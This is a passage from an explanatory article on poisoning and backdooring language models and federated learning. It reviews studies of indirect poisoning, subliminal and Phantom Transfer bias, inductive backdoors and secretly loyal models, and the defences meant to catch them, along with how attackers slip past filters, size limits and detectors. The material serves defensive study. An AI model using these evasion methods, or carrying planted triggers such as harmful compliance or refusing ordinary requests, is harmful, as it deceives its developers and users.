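where q is the poisoned share. With 3.125% poisoned, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including some. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, the chance is roughly 1 in 6,000, and the reader would still have to recognise the poison. Spot checks are therefore useful for fine-tuning data and close to useless for pretraining data.

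Searching the whole dataset by machine can also fail. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They composed other text that affected the models' parameters in a similar way to training on the secret itself, a method called indirect data poisoning. They intended it to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use it to plant something harmful.

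They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which 0.003% were poisoned. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. In a model that had never seen the poison, the probability of this happening for all n tokens of a random response would be

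(20 / V)ⁿ

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 49,136 tokens, a single match happens by chance about once in 2,457 attempts, and five out of five about once in 10¹⁷. With five-token responses, the smallest model had 20% of the tokens among its top 20 predictions, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%. In a separate test with one secret, four times as much clean text and the same amount of poison lowered the rate only from 25% to 20%.

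With this kind of poison, a developer who noticed the secret response after training and searched the stored data for it would find no match. But a simple filter before training would have caught the poison, because it was gibberish. A publicly available NVIDIA classifier, designed to remove low-quality text, rejected every poisoned passage. Bouaziz and colleagues don't say how much clean text the classifier would reject, and they had made no effort to disguise the poison. Still, a developer with open data might well run such a classifier just to improve quality, and would remove this poison without suspecting an attack.

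### Can harmless data carry a hidden preference?

Other poison has nothing visibly wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a "student" model on those lists after removing everything except numbers and separators. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats. Reading the lists wouldn't have revealed the trait, since they contained only numbers.

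The effect almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, a different company's model. An outsider who wants to poison a central dataset this way may not know which base model the developer will use, but a malicious contributor in federated learning always has a suitable teacher in the current model.

Even with the right teacher, the effect is unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. LoRA is a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

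W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

W₀ is a large grid of numbers, B and A are two much smaller ones, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so a contributor also has much less data to send.

The strength of the effect depended on the LoRA rank. Qwen named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. The 50.4% rate fell to 19.9% when the instructions named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and to 12.9% when there were no instructions.

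Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence is strong for open models. But Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies there.

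Harmless examples can also add up to something harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on outdated bird names sometimes made it behave like a person from an earlier century, and that training on facts about Hitler could make it adopt his persona. In an inductive backdoor, the model similarly infers both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that are each harmless. A hundred facts about one man's tastes and habits might each fit thousands of people, but together they fit only him. A filter that judges one example at a time would have no grounds to reject any of them.

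It is less clear why a model learns the persona as well as the facts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites related work that found a broad change of persona is the easier solution for the model to learn. It also mentions an objection from Minder and colleagues, who argue that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. In a federated network, other contributors would supply some of that ordinary data.

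### When the filter knows what to look for

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a form of subliminal learning that works between different companies' models. Their poisoned data consists of brief, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests. Models trained on it become concise, as the developer would expect, but also biased in favor of a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

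They tried to remove the poison with two filters. One compared how often each word appeared with its frequency in clean data, and the other asked an AI model to judge the examples. For comparison, they ran filters on an ordinary backdoor with an inserted nonsense word, and on two of the datasets by Betley and colleagues. In every case except the nonsense word, they tailored the word filter to the poison and told the AI judge exactly how the attack worked:

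| Poisoned dataset | Caught by word frequency | Caught by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted nonsense word | 100% | 100% |
| Hitler persona | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Catching about 5% of the poison, as in the last row, is hardly better than removing examples at random, because versions of the filters without inside knowledge wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Filtering the data with the informed AI judge reduced this to 64%, and having another model rewrite every answer in the training data reduced it to 60%.

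By contrast, an informed judge caught all the examples in both datasets that rely on generalisation. This is encouraging, but real developers don't know the attacker's plan, and the researchers didn't test an uninformed judge on those datasets.

The experiment also favoured the attacker because every example in the main tests was poisoned, which would be unusual in practice. When the researchers varied the mixture, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Clean data therefore dilutes this poison, unlike the poison in the 250-document experiment. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test human readers, though they say the examples looked harmless to them. The attack shows that filtering can fail almost completely, but it gave the model a preference for Reagan, which is far from making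 it sabotage code on command.

### How much does a full record of the data help?

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, compares developers who record all their training data with developers who don't. Both groups test the finished model for hidden goals and prevent anyone from secretly replacing it once it is deployed. The developers with records also keep them tamper-proof. They can filter the data before training and use it to guide their tests afterwards.

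The author thinks attackers are in a much stronger position without such a record, because the developer then has to find a hidden goal by studying the model alone, possibly without knowing the password that triggers it. The author doesn't expect this to reliably prevent the worst attacks, and considers it acceptable only as a temporary measure while companies build a recording system. The author most fears a model that is secretly loyal to one person, helps with AI research, and passes that loyalty on to its successors.

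Forethought published this in January 2026 as a rough research note and says it has less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The comparison is an argument about who has the advantage and is not based on an experiment. It is plausible, and the auditing study by Marks and colleagues gives it some support. The author would still put slightly more research effort into developers without records, about 55% against 40%, partly because their risk is higher and they may be the normal case if very capable AI arrives soon.

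The note doesn't discuss federated learning, in which the data stays with the contributors. A developer who wants to filter that data is no better off than if nobody had recorded it. Federated learning is worse in one respect, because contributors get access to the half-trained model in every round. The author worries that attackers with such access could create innocent-looking data to suit that particular model. In the contests the note proposes between attackers and defenders, the attackers get this access only if they fail without it.

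### What closed data takes away

A developer who cannot inspect the data loses the use of simple filters, which work very well against crude poison such as nonsense words, repeated links and gibberish. Unskilled attackers will probably use crude poison, so closing the data to inspection helps them most. It makes much less difference to an attacker who can produce data like Phantom Transfer's, which the filters would have missed anyway.

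Developers also find it harder to check provenance, meaning where each record came from and who has altered it since. The developer knows which hospital sent an update, but not whether the hospital added a public dataset to its own records. Provenance is valuable against subtle poison because a developer can reject a file from an unknown source even if every line in it looks fine.

Poison is also harder to trace to its source when the data cannot be inspected. With open data, a developer who suspects one supplier can train a model without that supplier's records and see whether the strange behaviour disappears. This would work even for indirect poisoning, where searching the data for the behaviour finds nothing. In plain federated learning, the developer can only leave out a whole contributor, and the others have to agree to train again.

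Being unable to inspect the data probably matters most for small, specialised datasets. Nobody could read 260 billion tokens, but ten chemists could divide up the 20,167 structures in the OpenFold3 project and look through them all in about two months, at ten minutes per structure. They might notice a ligand in an odd position that no general-purpose filter would flag. Currently, each company's chemists can check only their own company's structures.

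Reading the data would not have guaranteed a clean model in any of these cases. Forethought's author suspects that leading AI companies currently rely on testing the finished model and keep no tamper-proof record even of the data they can read. Many closed-data projects start from a model that someone else trained on web text. A hospital network that fine-tunes such a model could inspect every patient record and still inherit a backdoor from a web page.

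## Can bad updates be detected or blunted?

A developer who can't read the data can still limit how far any one update moves the model, which blunts an attack without identifying the attacker, or try to find and discard bad updates. Both approaches stop crude attacks but have trouble when honest contributors differ a lot from one another.

### Limiting the size of every update

Norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, is the simplest defence. The norm of an update, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a limit of C, the clipped update is

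Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

For example, the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5, so a limit of 1 turns it into (0.6, 0.8). The aggregator then averages the K clipped updates and may add random noise:

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/K) · Σₖ Δ′ₖ + noise

If clipping limits each update to a size of 1 and there are 100 contributors, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.01 in a round, which is why clipping defeats model replacement. To shift the model by 1, the attacker has to take part in at least 100 rounds, even if honest training never pushes the model back.

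That is a serious obstacle in a network of millions of phones, where the aggregator may choose each phone only about five times. It is a much smaller obstacle among five companies, because each company takes part in every round and can move the average by 0.2 each time. One company could therefore shift the model by 1 in five rounds.

The limit is also hard to choose. If honest updates usually have a norm of 3, a limit of 1 cuts them to about a third of their size and slows training, while a limit of 10 lets an attacker send an update more than three times the usual size. Honest updates shrink as training goes on, so a limit that suits the early rounds will be too high later.

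Some developers add noise to blur the small, precise changes that a backdoor may depend on. They usually add much less than differential privacy would need to hide one contributor's data.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues argued for combining clipping with a little noise. On a handwriting task, this combination stopped most of the backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the clipping limit and kept its updates within it. But as Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) point out in *BaFFLe*, the honest contributors in that study held correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting. Their training therefore worked directly against the backdoor.

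The rare-input attacks by Wang and colleagues removed this advantage, and Neurotoxin's backdoors survived for many rounds despite clipping. Clipping only slows a patient attacker, but it is still well worth using because it has little downside and rules out the most powerful single-round attack.

### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far. The coordinate-wise median looks at each parameter separately, sorts the K values that contributors sent for it, and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest:

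trimmed mean = (1 / (K − 2b)) · (x₍b+1₎ + … + x₍K−b₎)

Here x₍₁₎ is the smallest value and x₍K₎ the largest. Suppose five contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter. The ordinary mean is 10.84, which is far from the first four values. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with b = 1, which averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

Both rules can produce an update that nobody sent, because the middle value for one parameter may come from one contributor and the middle value for the next from another. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps each update whole. The developer chooses f, the number of attackers it wants to withstand, and the aggregator gives every update a score:

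s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum covers only the K − f − 2 updates closest to update i. The aggregator uses only the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, Krum compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, 0.02 for 1.0 and 1.1, and about 4,773 for 50. Krum would pick 1.0 or 1.1, which are tied, and discard the other three honest updates as well as the attacker's.

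### An attacker who looks honest, and an honest contributor who doesn't

The value 50 is easy to deal with because it is absurd. The same rules do less well if the first four contributors send the same values and the fifth sends something more plausible:

| Fifth value | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.44 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

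Without the fifth contributor, the mean and the median would both be 1.05. An attacker who sends 1.2 moves the median by 0.05, as far as one who sends 50, but the update looks like everyone else's. If the attacker did this for 20 rounds and honest training didn't correct the drift, the total shift would be 1. Attackers who only poison their data often send ordinary-looking updates like this.

The 3.0 might come from an honest children's hospital. The median treats it the same as the attacker's 50, as one more value above the middle, so the model learns very little from the hospital's cases, which may have been the reason for the project.

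The median can fail completely if every contributor is unusual. Suppose three contributors each have examples of a different disease, and each disease depends on a different parameter. They send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model learns nothing from the median, which is (0, 0, 0), whereas the mean is a third of the desired change in every parameter, so the model would slowly learn all three diseases.

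Something very similar happened in an experiment by Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 20 contributors, whose data differed sharply, and made nine of them malicious. The attackers trained their updates to stay close to the current model. The table shows the result of one round:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
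|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |
| Attack without a defence | 80% | 61.5% |
| Differential-privacy noise | 80% | 50.6% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The median removed the backdoor but left the model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Krum picked a malicious update because it favours updates that are close to others, and the honest ones were scattered. The test was harsh, with almost half the contributors malicious, and the researchers who ran it also developed CrowdGuard. It still shows that a rule can perform very badly when honest contributors differ from one another.

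### Why no rule can solve this completely

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that part of the problem is unavoidable, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). Let δ be the share of contributors who may be malicious, and let ζ² measure how much the honest contributors' gradients vary around their average. For any training method, there are some honest contributors for whom the finished model will satisfy

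E‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ c · δ · ζ²

∇f(w) is the honest contributors' average gradient at the finished model, which would be zero if training had fully succeeded. E is the expected value and c is a constant. More rounds of training can't bring the error below this level.

For example, suppose four contributors send 0 and one sends 3. If all five are honest, the correct average is 0.6, but if the fifth is an attacker, the correct answer is 0. The aggregator receives the same five numbers either way, so it has to give the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.3 in one of the two cases. If all five are honest, the variance ζ² is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44. The squared error of 0.09 equals δ · ζ² divided by 3.2, which is consistent with the formula.

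The limit hardly matters for a phone network with 0.01% of devices compromised, because δ is so small, but it matters a great deal when one of five companies is dishonest, unless the companies' data is very similar. The theorem covers general error, and a backdoor that affects only rare inputs may need much less error than the limit allows.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy: put contributors into small random groups, average each group's updates, and apply a robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, but one attacker can spoil a whole group's average, so the groups have to stay small.

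The same reasoning applies to detectors, which can only work when planting a backdoor leaves some mark that honest training doesn't. If an attacker behaves exactly like an honest contributor with strange data, the developer can't identify it from what it sends and needs outside evidence, such as an inspection of the attacker's records. The detectors below rely on different marks.

### Comparing the updates with one another

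Early detectors measured the size or direction of each whole update. An attacker who knows which measure is used can train an update to look normal on it, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* that such measures are also too coarse, because the ranges for honest and malicious updates overlap.

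Their method, ARIBA, cuts each update into fragments. In an image network, a fragment might be the changes to one small filter that detects edges or textures. The aggregator measures how unusual each fragment is compared with all the others:

d = √( (M − M̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M − M̄) )

M is the fragment, M̄ is the average fragment, and Σ describes how a fragment's entries normally vary together. A deviation of 1 is ordinary in an entry that usually varies by 10, but very unusual in one that usually varies by 0.1. The aggregator counts each contributor's outlying fragments and removes the contributors with the most.

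The developer has to give ARIBA an estimate of the number of attackers, and the method removes that many contributors even if there are no attackers. If the estimate is three and everyone is honest, it removes three honest contributors, probably the ones with the most unusual data.

Language models pose a further difficulty because their updates are so large and varied. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, noticed that malicious contributors may agree with one another too much. They all train towards the same hidden behaviour, while honest contributors are working on different material. FedGraph therefore measures the similarity in direction of every pair of updates:

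similarity = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The similarity is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The aggregator links any two contributors with a similarity above 0.8. It then describes each contributor by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others. In one round, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, while the six honest contributors had no links. The aggregator groups contributors with similar descriptions and leaves out those who don't fit the largest group, which it assumes to be honest.

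Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with ten contributors, of whom up to four were malicious and poisoned half their data. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, over five kinds of trigger:

| Planted behaviour | No defence | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 43–57% | 1–21% |
| Insulting the user | 44–92% | 0% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 40–91% | 0–18% |
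| Misjudging the mood of a sentence | 67–74% | 37–46% |

According to the abstract, success rates consistently fell below 10%, but several of these did not. The last row overstates the trigger's effect, which was small. The defended model was poor at the task and made the same mistake on 34% to 45% of sentences without the trigger. In the first row, the undefended model answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger, so the attackers had damaged its safeguards in general more than they had planted a backdoor.

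In the insult test, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious contributors on average and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. Two older detectors did far worse. FLAME, which groups updates by direction and then clips them and adds noise, caught 16% of the attackers and excluded half the honest contributors. A detector this poor can be worse than none because it can increase the attackers' share of the remaining contributors. With four attackers among ten contributors, FLAME would leave on average about 3.4 attackers and 3 honest contributors, raising the attackers' share from 40% to 53%.

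FedGraph also failed in a test with three attackers instead of four and a trigger that mentioned the year 2024. It caught only 17% of the attackers, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more than the 31% without any defence. The honest contributors also varied less than real organisations would, because the researchers made their data differ mainly in text length. A hospital and a law firm would differ in many other ways, while three hospitals in the same chain might be similar enough to look suspicious.

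Chen and colleagues didn't design an attack to evade FedGraph. They argue that an attacker who wants to hide must use fewer contributors or less poison, which weakens the backdoor. With one attacker in ten, the average success rate was only about 10% even without a defence. When the attackers doubled the size of their updates, the model broke down and repeated "2024". These points are reasonable, but they don't cover an attacker who keeps all its contributors and makes their updates less alike.

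It is unclear how much FedGraph reduces accuracy. Its model wrote better text than the undefended one on all four of the researchers' measures, but they don't report those measures for a model trained without attackers. With 50 contributors, the extra comparisons made each round about 20% longer.

### Asking other contributors to test the model

A developer without suitable test data can ask contributors to test the model on their own data. In BaFFLe, the aggregator sends the newly combined model to ten randomly chosen contributors, along with about 20 earlier versions. Each contributor runs all these models on its own labelled pictures and records the errors for every class.

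The contributor then compares how much the errors changed in the latest version with how much they changed in earlier ones, and votes to reject the new version if the latest changes are out of line. For example, if the error rate for cars went from 8.0% to 8.4% to 7.9% in earlier rounds and now jumps to 12%, the new version is suspicious. If enough contributors vote to reject it, the aggregator discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

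None of these contributors needs an example of the trigger, because the method relies on side effects. Teaching a model that cars in front of striped walls are birds may also change how it classifies some ordinary cars or birds. An attacker can remove these side effects on its own pictures, but it can't check for them on pictures it has never seen.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 contributors on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on handwritten characters. With 20 earlier versions of the model and five votes needed to reject a round, it caught every attack in the main tests and wrongly rejected at most 4.3% of clean rounds. With only ten earlier versions, it missed every attack on the handwriting model. The handwriting attack should have been easier to notice, because it made the model misread a whole class of characters instead of only rare ones.

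BaFFLe was also tested against an attacker who knew the method and its settings and submitted only updates that passed the check on the attacker's own data. When the contributors and the server all voted, BaFFLe caught every such attack. Contributors voting without the server missed 11% of attacks in one of three data splits, and the server alone missed a third in two of the three. This supports the idea that varied private data is hard for an attacker to anticipate, although, judging by the percentages, each setting probably included only about nine attacks.

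Malicious contributors get to vote as well. Suppose n contributors vote, m of them are malicious, and a share ρ of the honest ones judge the model wrongly because their data doesn't reveal the problem. The honest contributors who judge it correctly must outnumber the attackers:

(1 − ρ) · (n − m) > m

With ten voters and ρ = 0.5, the system can withstand three malicious voters but not four. This limit is stricter than an ordinary majority because honest contributors also make mistakes.

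Sending so many models uses a lot of bandwidth. In the tests, each model was about 10 megabytes, so a contributor had to download about 200 megabytes, or perhaps 20 megabytes with compression. Twenty models the size of the OpenFold3 project's updates would total about 40 gigabytes.

BaFFLe did worse in later tests by Rieger and colleagues. When attackers kept their updates close to the current model, the attack success rate was 80%. Rieger and colleagues used a less fully trained model than Andreina and colleagues had. They also normally made nine of 20 contributors malicious, more than BaFFLe can withstand, which may explain some of the difference. Their more basic objection was that a careful backdoor need not change the model's final answers on ordinary pictures at all.

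CrowdGuard therefore examines the output of each layer in the network, and it tests each contributor's model separately before combining them. A contributor runs its own pictures through another contributor's model and measures how far each layer's output has moved from that of the current shared model. It divides this distance by the distance for its own model, which it knows was trained honestly, then subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose its own model moved a layer's output by 2, a second model moved it by 2.2, and a third moved it by 4. The second model has a ratio of 1.1 and a result of 0.01, while the third has a ratio of 2 and a result of 1. The third model's distance is about 1.8 times the second's, but its result is 100 times as large.

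Statistical tests then check whether the results look like a single group or contain outliers. If they find outliers, the contributor splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious, and repeats the tests on the rest. This repetition helps when different attackers have planted different backdoors. The aggregator clusters the votes in a similar way, to remove contributors who vote dishonestly.

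Letting contributors examine each other's models would normally expose private data. CrowdGuard runs the tests in secure enclaves, so neither the contributors nor the server's operator can read the individual models. In the main timing test, a contributor took about 30 seconds to check 20 models, compared with 18 seconds outside an enclave. That is a small delay for a company or hospital, but many phones can't run such software in protected hardware. The design also assumes that nobody can break into the enclaves.

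On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as honest or malicious in almost every experiment, with no loss of accuracy. The exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor didn't take hold. It also accepted all the honest contributors when 40% of them had the same unusual main class. The attackers knew the method, and CrowdGuard caught both those who tried to stay close to the shared model and those who tried to imitate an honest model's internal outputs.

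This is the strongest result among these detectors, but it comes from small image models with 10 to 100 contributors and an honest majority. The researchers argue that an attacker can't match honest behaviour on pictures it has never seen. This argument is less convincing for companies or hospitals whose data an outsider can guess quite well. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a language model, where the current version has to answer almost any question.

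### When privacy noise hides the poison

Detectors need honest updates to have a recognisable shape, and privacy noise blurs it. Suppose every contributor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of 16 million parameters. That is tiny for any one parameter, but the noise as a whole has a norm of

0.001 · √16,000,000 = 4

If the update itself has a norm of 1, the aggregator receives mostly noise. The noise lowers the similarity between two identical updates from 1 to about 1/17, or 0.06. FedGraph would no longer link them, and Krum would mostly compare one contributor's noise with another's.

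*DP-Poison*, a paper published by ACM in 2025, describes an attack hidden in the random noise that contributors are supposed to add to protect their data. A malicious contributor can choose noise that serves the attack but still looks like privacy protection. The poisoned update can then get past robust aggregation rules, because noise is expected in every update and gives little reason for suspicion.

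Noise can also weaken a backdoor, depending on the amount. When Chen and colleagues tested standard differential privacy, strong noise cut the attack success rate to zero for all five triggers, but it also made the language model produce nonsense. FLAME's milder noise left success rates between 47% and 87%. In the image test by Rieger and colleagues, noise lowered accuracy by 11 points and left the backdoor as strong as before. Sun and colleagues found a useful middle level, but on an easier task and with honest contributors who could correct the backdoor. Developers shouldn't assume that noise added for privacy will also protect the model.

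### What secure aggregation takes away

Most of these defences require the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The updates 2, 5 and −1 add up to 6, and so do 0, 0 and 6, but the first set has a median of 2 and the second a median of 0. An aggregator that has only the total therefore can't calculate the median. It can't calculate Krum's distances or FedGraph's similarities either.

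Even clipping becomes unreliable, because the aggregator can't shrink an update it can't see. It has to ask contributors to clip their own updates, and an attacker won't. Cryptographic proofs that each update is small enough can solve this problem, but they add overhead.

BaFFLe avoids the conflict because contributors test only the combined model. But if they reject it, the aggregator has to discard the whole round, and the attacker, still unidentified, can try again. CrowdGuard runs the inspection in enclaves instead of using masks, which requires trusting the hardware.

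Another compromise is to reveal totals for small groups. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) assigns contributors to random groups and shows the aggregator only the leading digits of each number in a group's total. These are enough to notice a large deviation, but they reveal less about the group's data than the full total would. Nobody knows who is in which group, so attackers can't arrange to spread themselves evenly across the groups.

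Grouping makes an oversized update much easier to detect. One update of size 100 moves the average of a network of 1,000 by 0.1, but moves the average of a group of 37 by 2.7. The aggregator measures how far each group's result is from the current model and how widely these distances are spread. If the spread is more than, say, 1.2 times its recent average, it replaces the most distant group's result with the current model and checks again.

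Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 contributors in 27 groups training an image model on CIFAR-10. When attackers acted near the end of training, the method detected every attack in most settings and removed nearly all of the malicious updates, without rejecting clean groups. When five attackers were present from the beginning, some malicious updates got through in the first few rounds, but later training by honest contributors erased their effect.

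The simulated attackers cooperated and tried to keep their updates close to the current model, so this was a partial test against an informed opponent. But the design relies on attackers having to enlarge their updates to succeed. The rare-input attacks by Wang and colleagues don't require this, and an update of ordinary size would be hard to detect from a group's total.

Group size is a trade-off between privacy and detection. A group of one would show the aggregator everything about a contributor's update, while a single group of 1,000 would be ordinary secure aggregation. Groups of 37 also make training easy to disrupt, because removing a group with one attacker discards the work of 36 honest contributors. When attackers outnumbered the groups, which takes only 28 of the 1,000 contributors, the aggregator replaced most of the groups in every round and training stalled.

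## Can contributors prove that their updates are sound?

Secure aggregation hides each update from the developer, but a contributor can still prove, without revealing the update, that it is within a size limit, that an agreed program computed it, or that the training data passed an agreed test. These proofs don't show that the data is accurate. For example, a hospital that labels a diseased scan "healthy" can still prove that it ran the agreed training program on that scan.

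### Proving that a hidden update is small

Under ordinary secure aggregation, the developer has to trust contributors to clip their own updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that trust by requiring each contributor to send a cryptographic commitment for every number in its update, along with a proof that the numbers are within the clipping limit.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The aggregator can't read the number inside, and the contributor can't change it later. RoFL calculates the commitment to a number w as

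c = g^w · h^r

Here r is a secret mask, and g and h are public values. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the arithmetic also works with g = 2, h = 3 and values that wrap round at 23. The updates below are the 2, 5 and −1 from the earlier example of secure aggregation, with new masks that cancel:

| Contributor | Update | Mask | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
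| C | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| Combined | 6 | 0 | 18 |

For A, 2² · 3³ is 108, which wraps round to 16. The aggregator multiplies the three commitments to get 64, which wraps round to 18. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, and the masks add up to zero, so the result depends only on the total of the updates. The aggregator tries successive powers of 2 until it finds that 2⁶ also gives 18, so it learns that the total is 6 without opening any individual commitment.

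The contributor must then show that the number in each envelope is small, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 7, a contributor could commit separately to three binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and show that the digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1, add up to the number in the original envelope. A larger number, such as 9, would need a fourth digit. The proof consists of answers to random challenges, which a contributor making a false claim would have almost no chance of answering correctly.

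To prove that an update's overall norm is within a limit, the contributor also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. However, the values wrap around to 0 at a fixed size, which can make a large update look tiny. If they wrapped at 100, for example, the square of an entry of 10 would be recorded as 0. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each entry is small enough to prevent this.

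Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update norms that contributors report, so that the limit shrinks as honest updates do. A few false reports have little effect on the median, so contributors don't have to prove that their reports are true.

EIFFeL and ACORN also combine secure aggregation with cryptographic checks on each hidden update. In EIFFeL, the contributors help to check one another's proofs.

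### What do the proofs cost?

RoFL took 154 seconds on a powerful machine, and almost eight minutes on a weaker one, to prove that each of 262,000 numbers was within a limit. A neural network with that many parameters is very small, but a rank-8 LoRA update to four 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrices has about the same number, so the method could suit some fine-tuning of language models.

Spot checks make it much faster. The contributor commits to its whole update first, and the aggregator then picks the entries it wants proofs for. If a share v of the entries breaks the limit and the aggregator checks m of them, the chance of missing every violation is about

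(1 − v)^m

Lycklama and colleagues assumed that a useful attack would have to exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of entries, and they accepted a 1 in 100 million chance of missing it. That requires about 3,700 checks, which cut the time from 154 seconds to 9. An attacker who needed only one oversized entry would escape detection about 99% of the time, though they think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Spot checks also can't enforce a limit on the overall norm, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

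They measured complete training runs with 48 contributors. These are the times per round with a limit on each entry:

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | Every entry checked | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (estimate) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (estimate) | 1,114 s |

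The text model had the smallest relative slowdown because training it took so long anyway. Accuracy hardly changed.

Spot checks don't shrink uploads much, since the contributor still has to send every commitment. For 262,000 parameters, each contributor uploaded 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. At that ratio, one of the 2-gigabyte updates in the OpenFold3 project would grow to almost 100 gigabytes. Size proofs are practical for small models and small corrections to large ones, but not yet for full updates to large models.

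### Backdoors that fit within the limit

Lycklama and colleagues also tested how much protection a size limit gives. One attacker took part in every round, alongside 29 honest contributors in the digit test and 39 in the photograph test. When the attacker targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time throughout training.

The result was different when the attacker used rare inputs, such as European-style 7s and Southwest Airlines planes, much as Wang and colleagues had. Although every update was within the limit, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 rounds for the planes. An attacker could also plant these backdoors by training normally on poisoned data, so a proof that the updates were within the size limit would have been true.

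The researchers explain that a good model has to memorise some rare examples, because it has too few of them to learn a general rule. A size limit can't distinguish a rare true example from a rare false one. They consider the attack unlikely in a large phone network, where the same attacker would seldom take part, but a group of five companies doesn't have that protection.

### Proving which program computed the update

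A secure enclave can establish more than a size proof, because it can show that a particular program produced the update. The evidence is an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which code is running. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and publishes what others need to recognise its signatures.
2. The developer publishes the training program. Anyone can calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if one character of the program changes.
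3. The contributor's processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
4. The aggregator sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number, the fingerprint and a public encryption key whose secret half never leaves the enclave.
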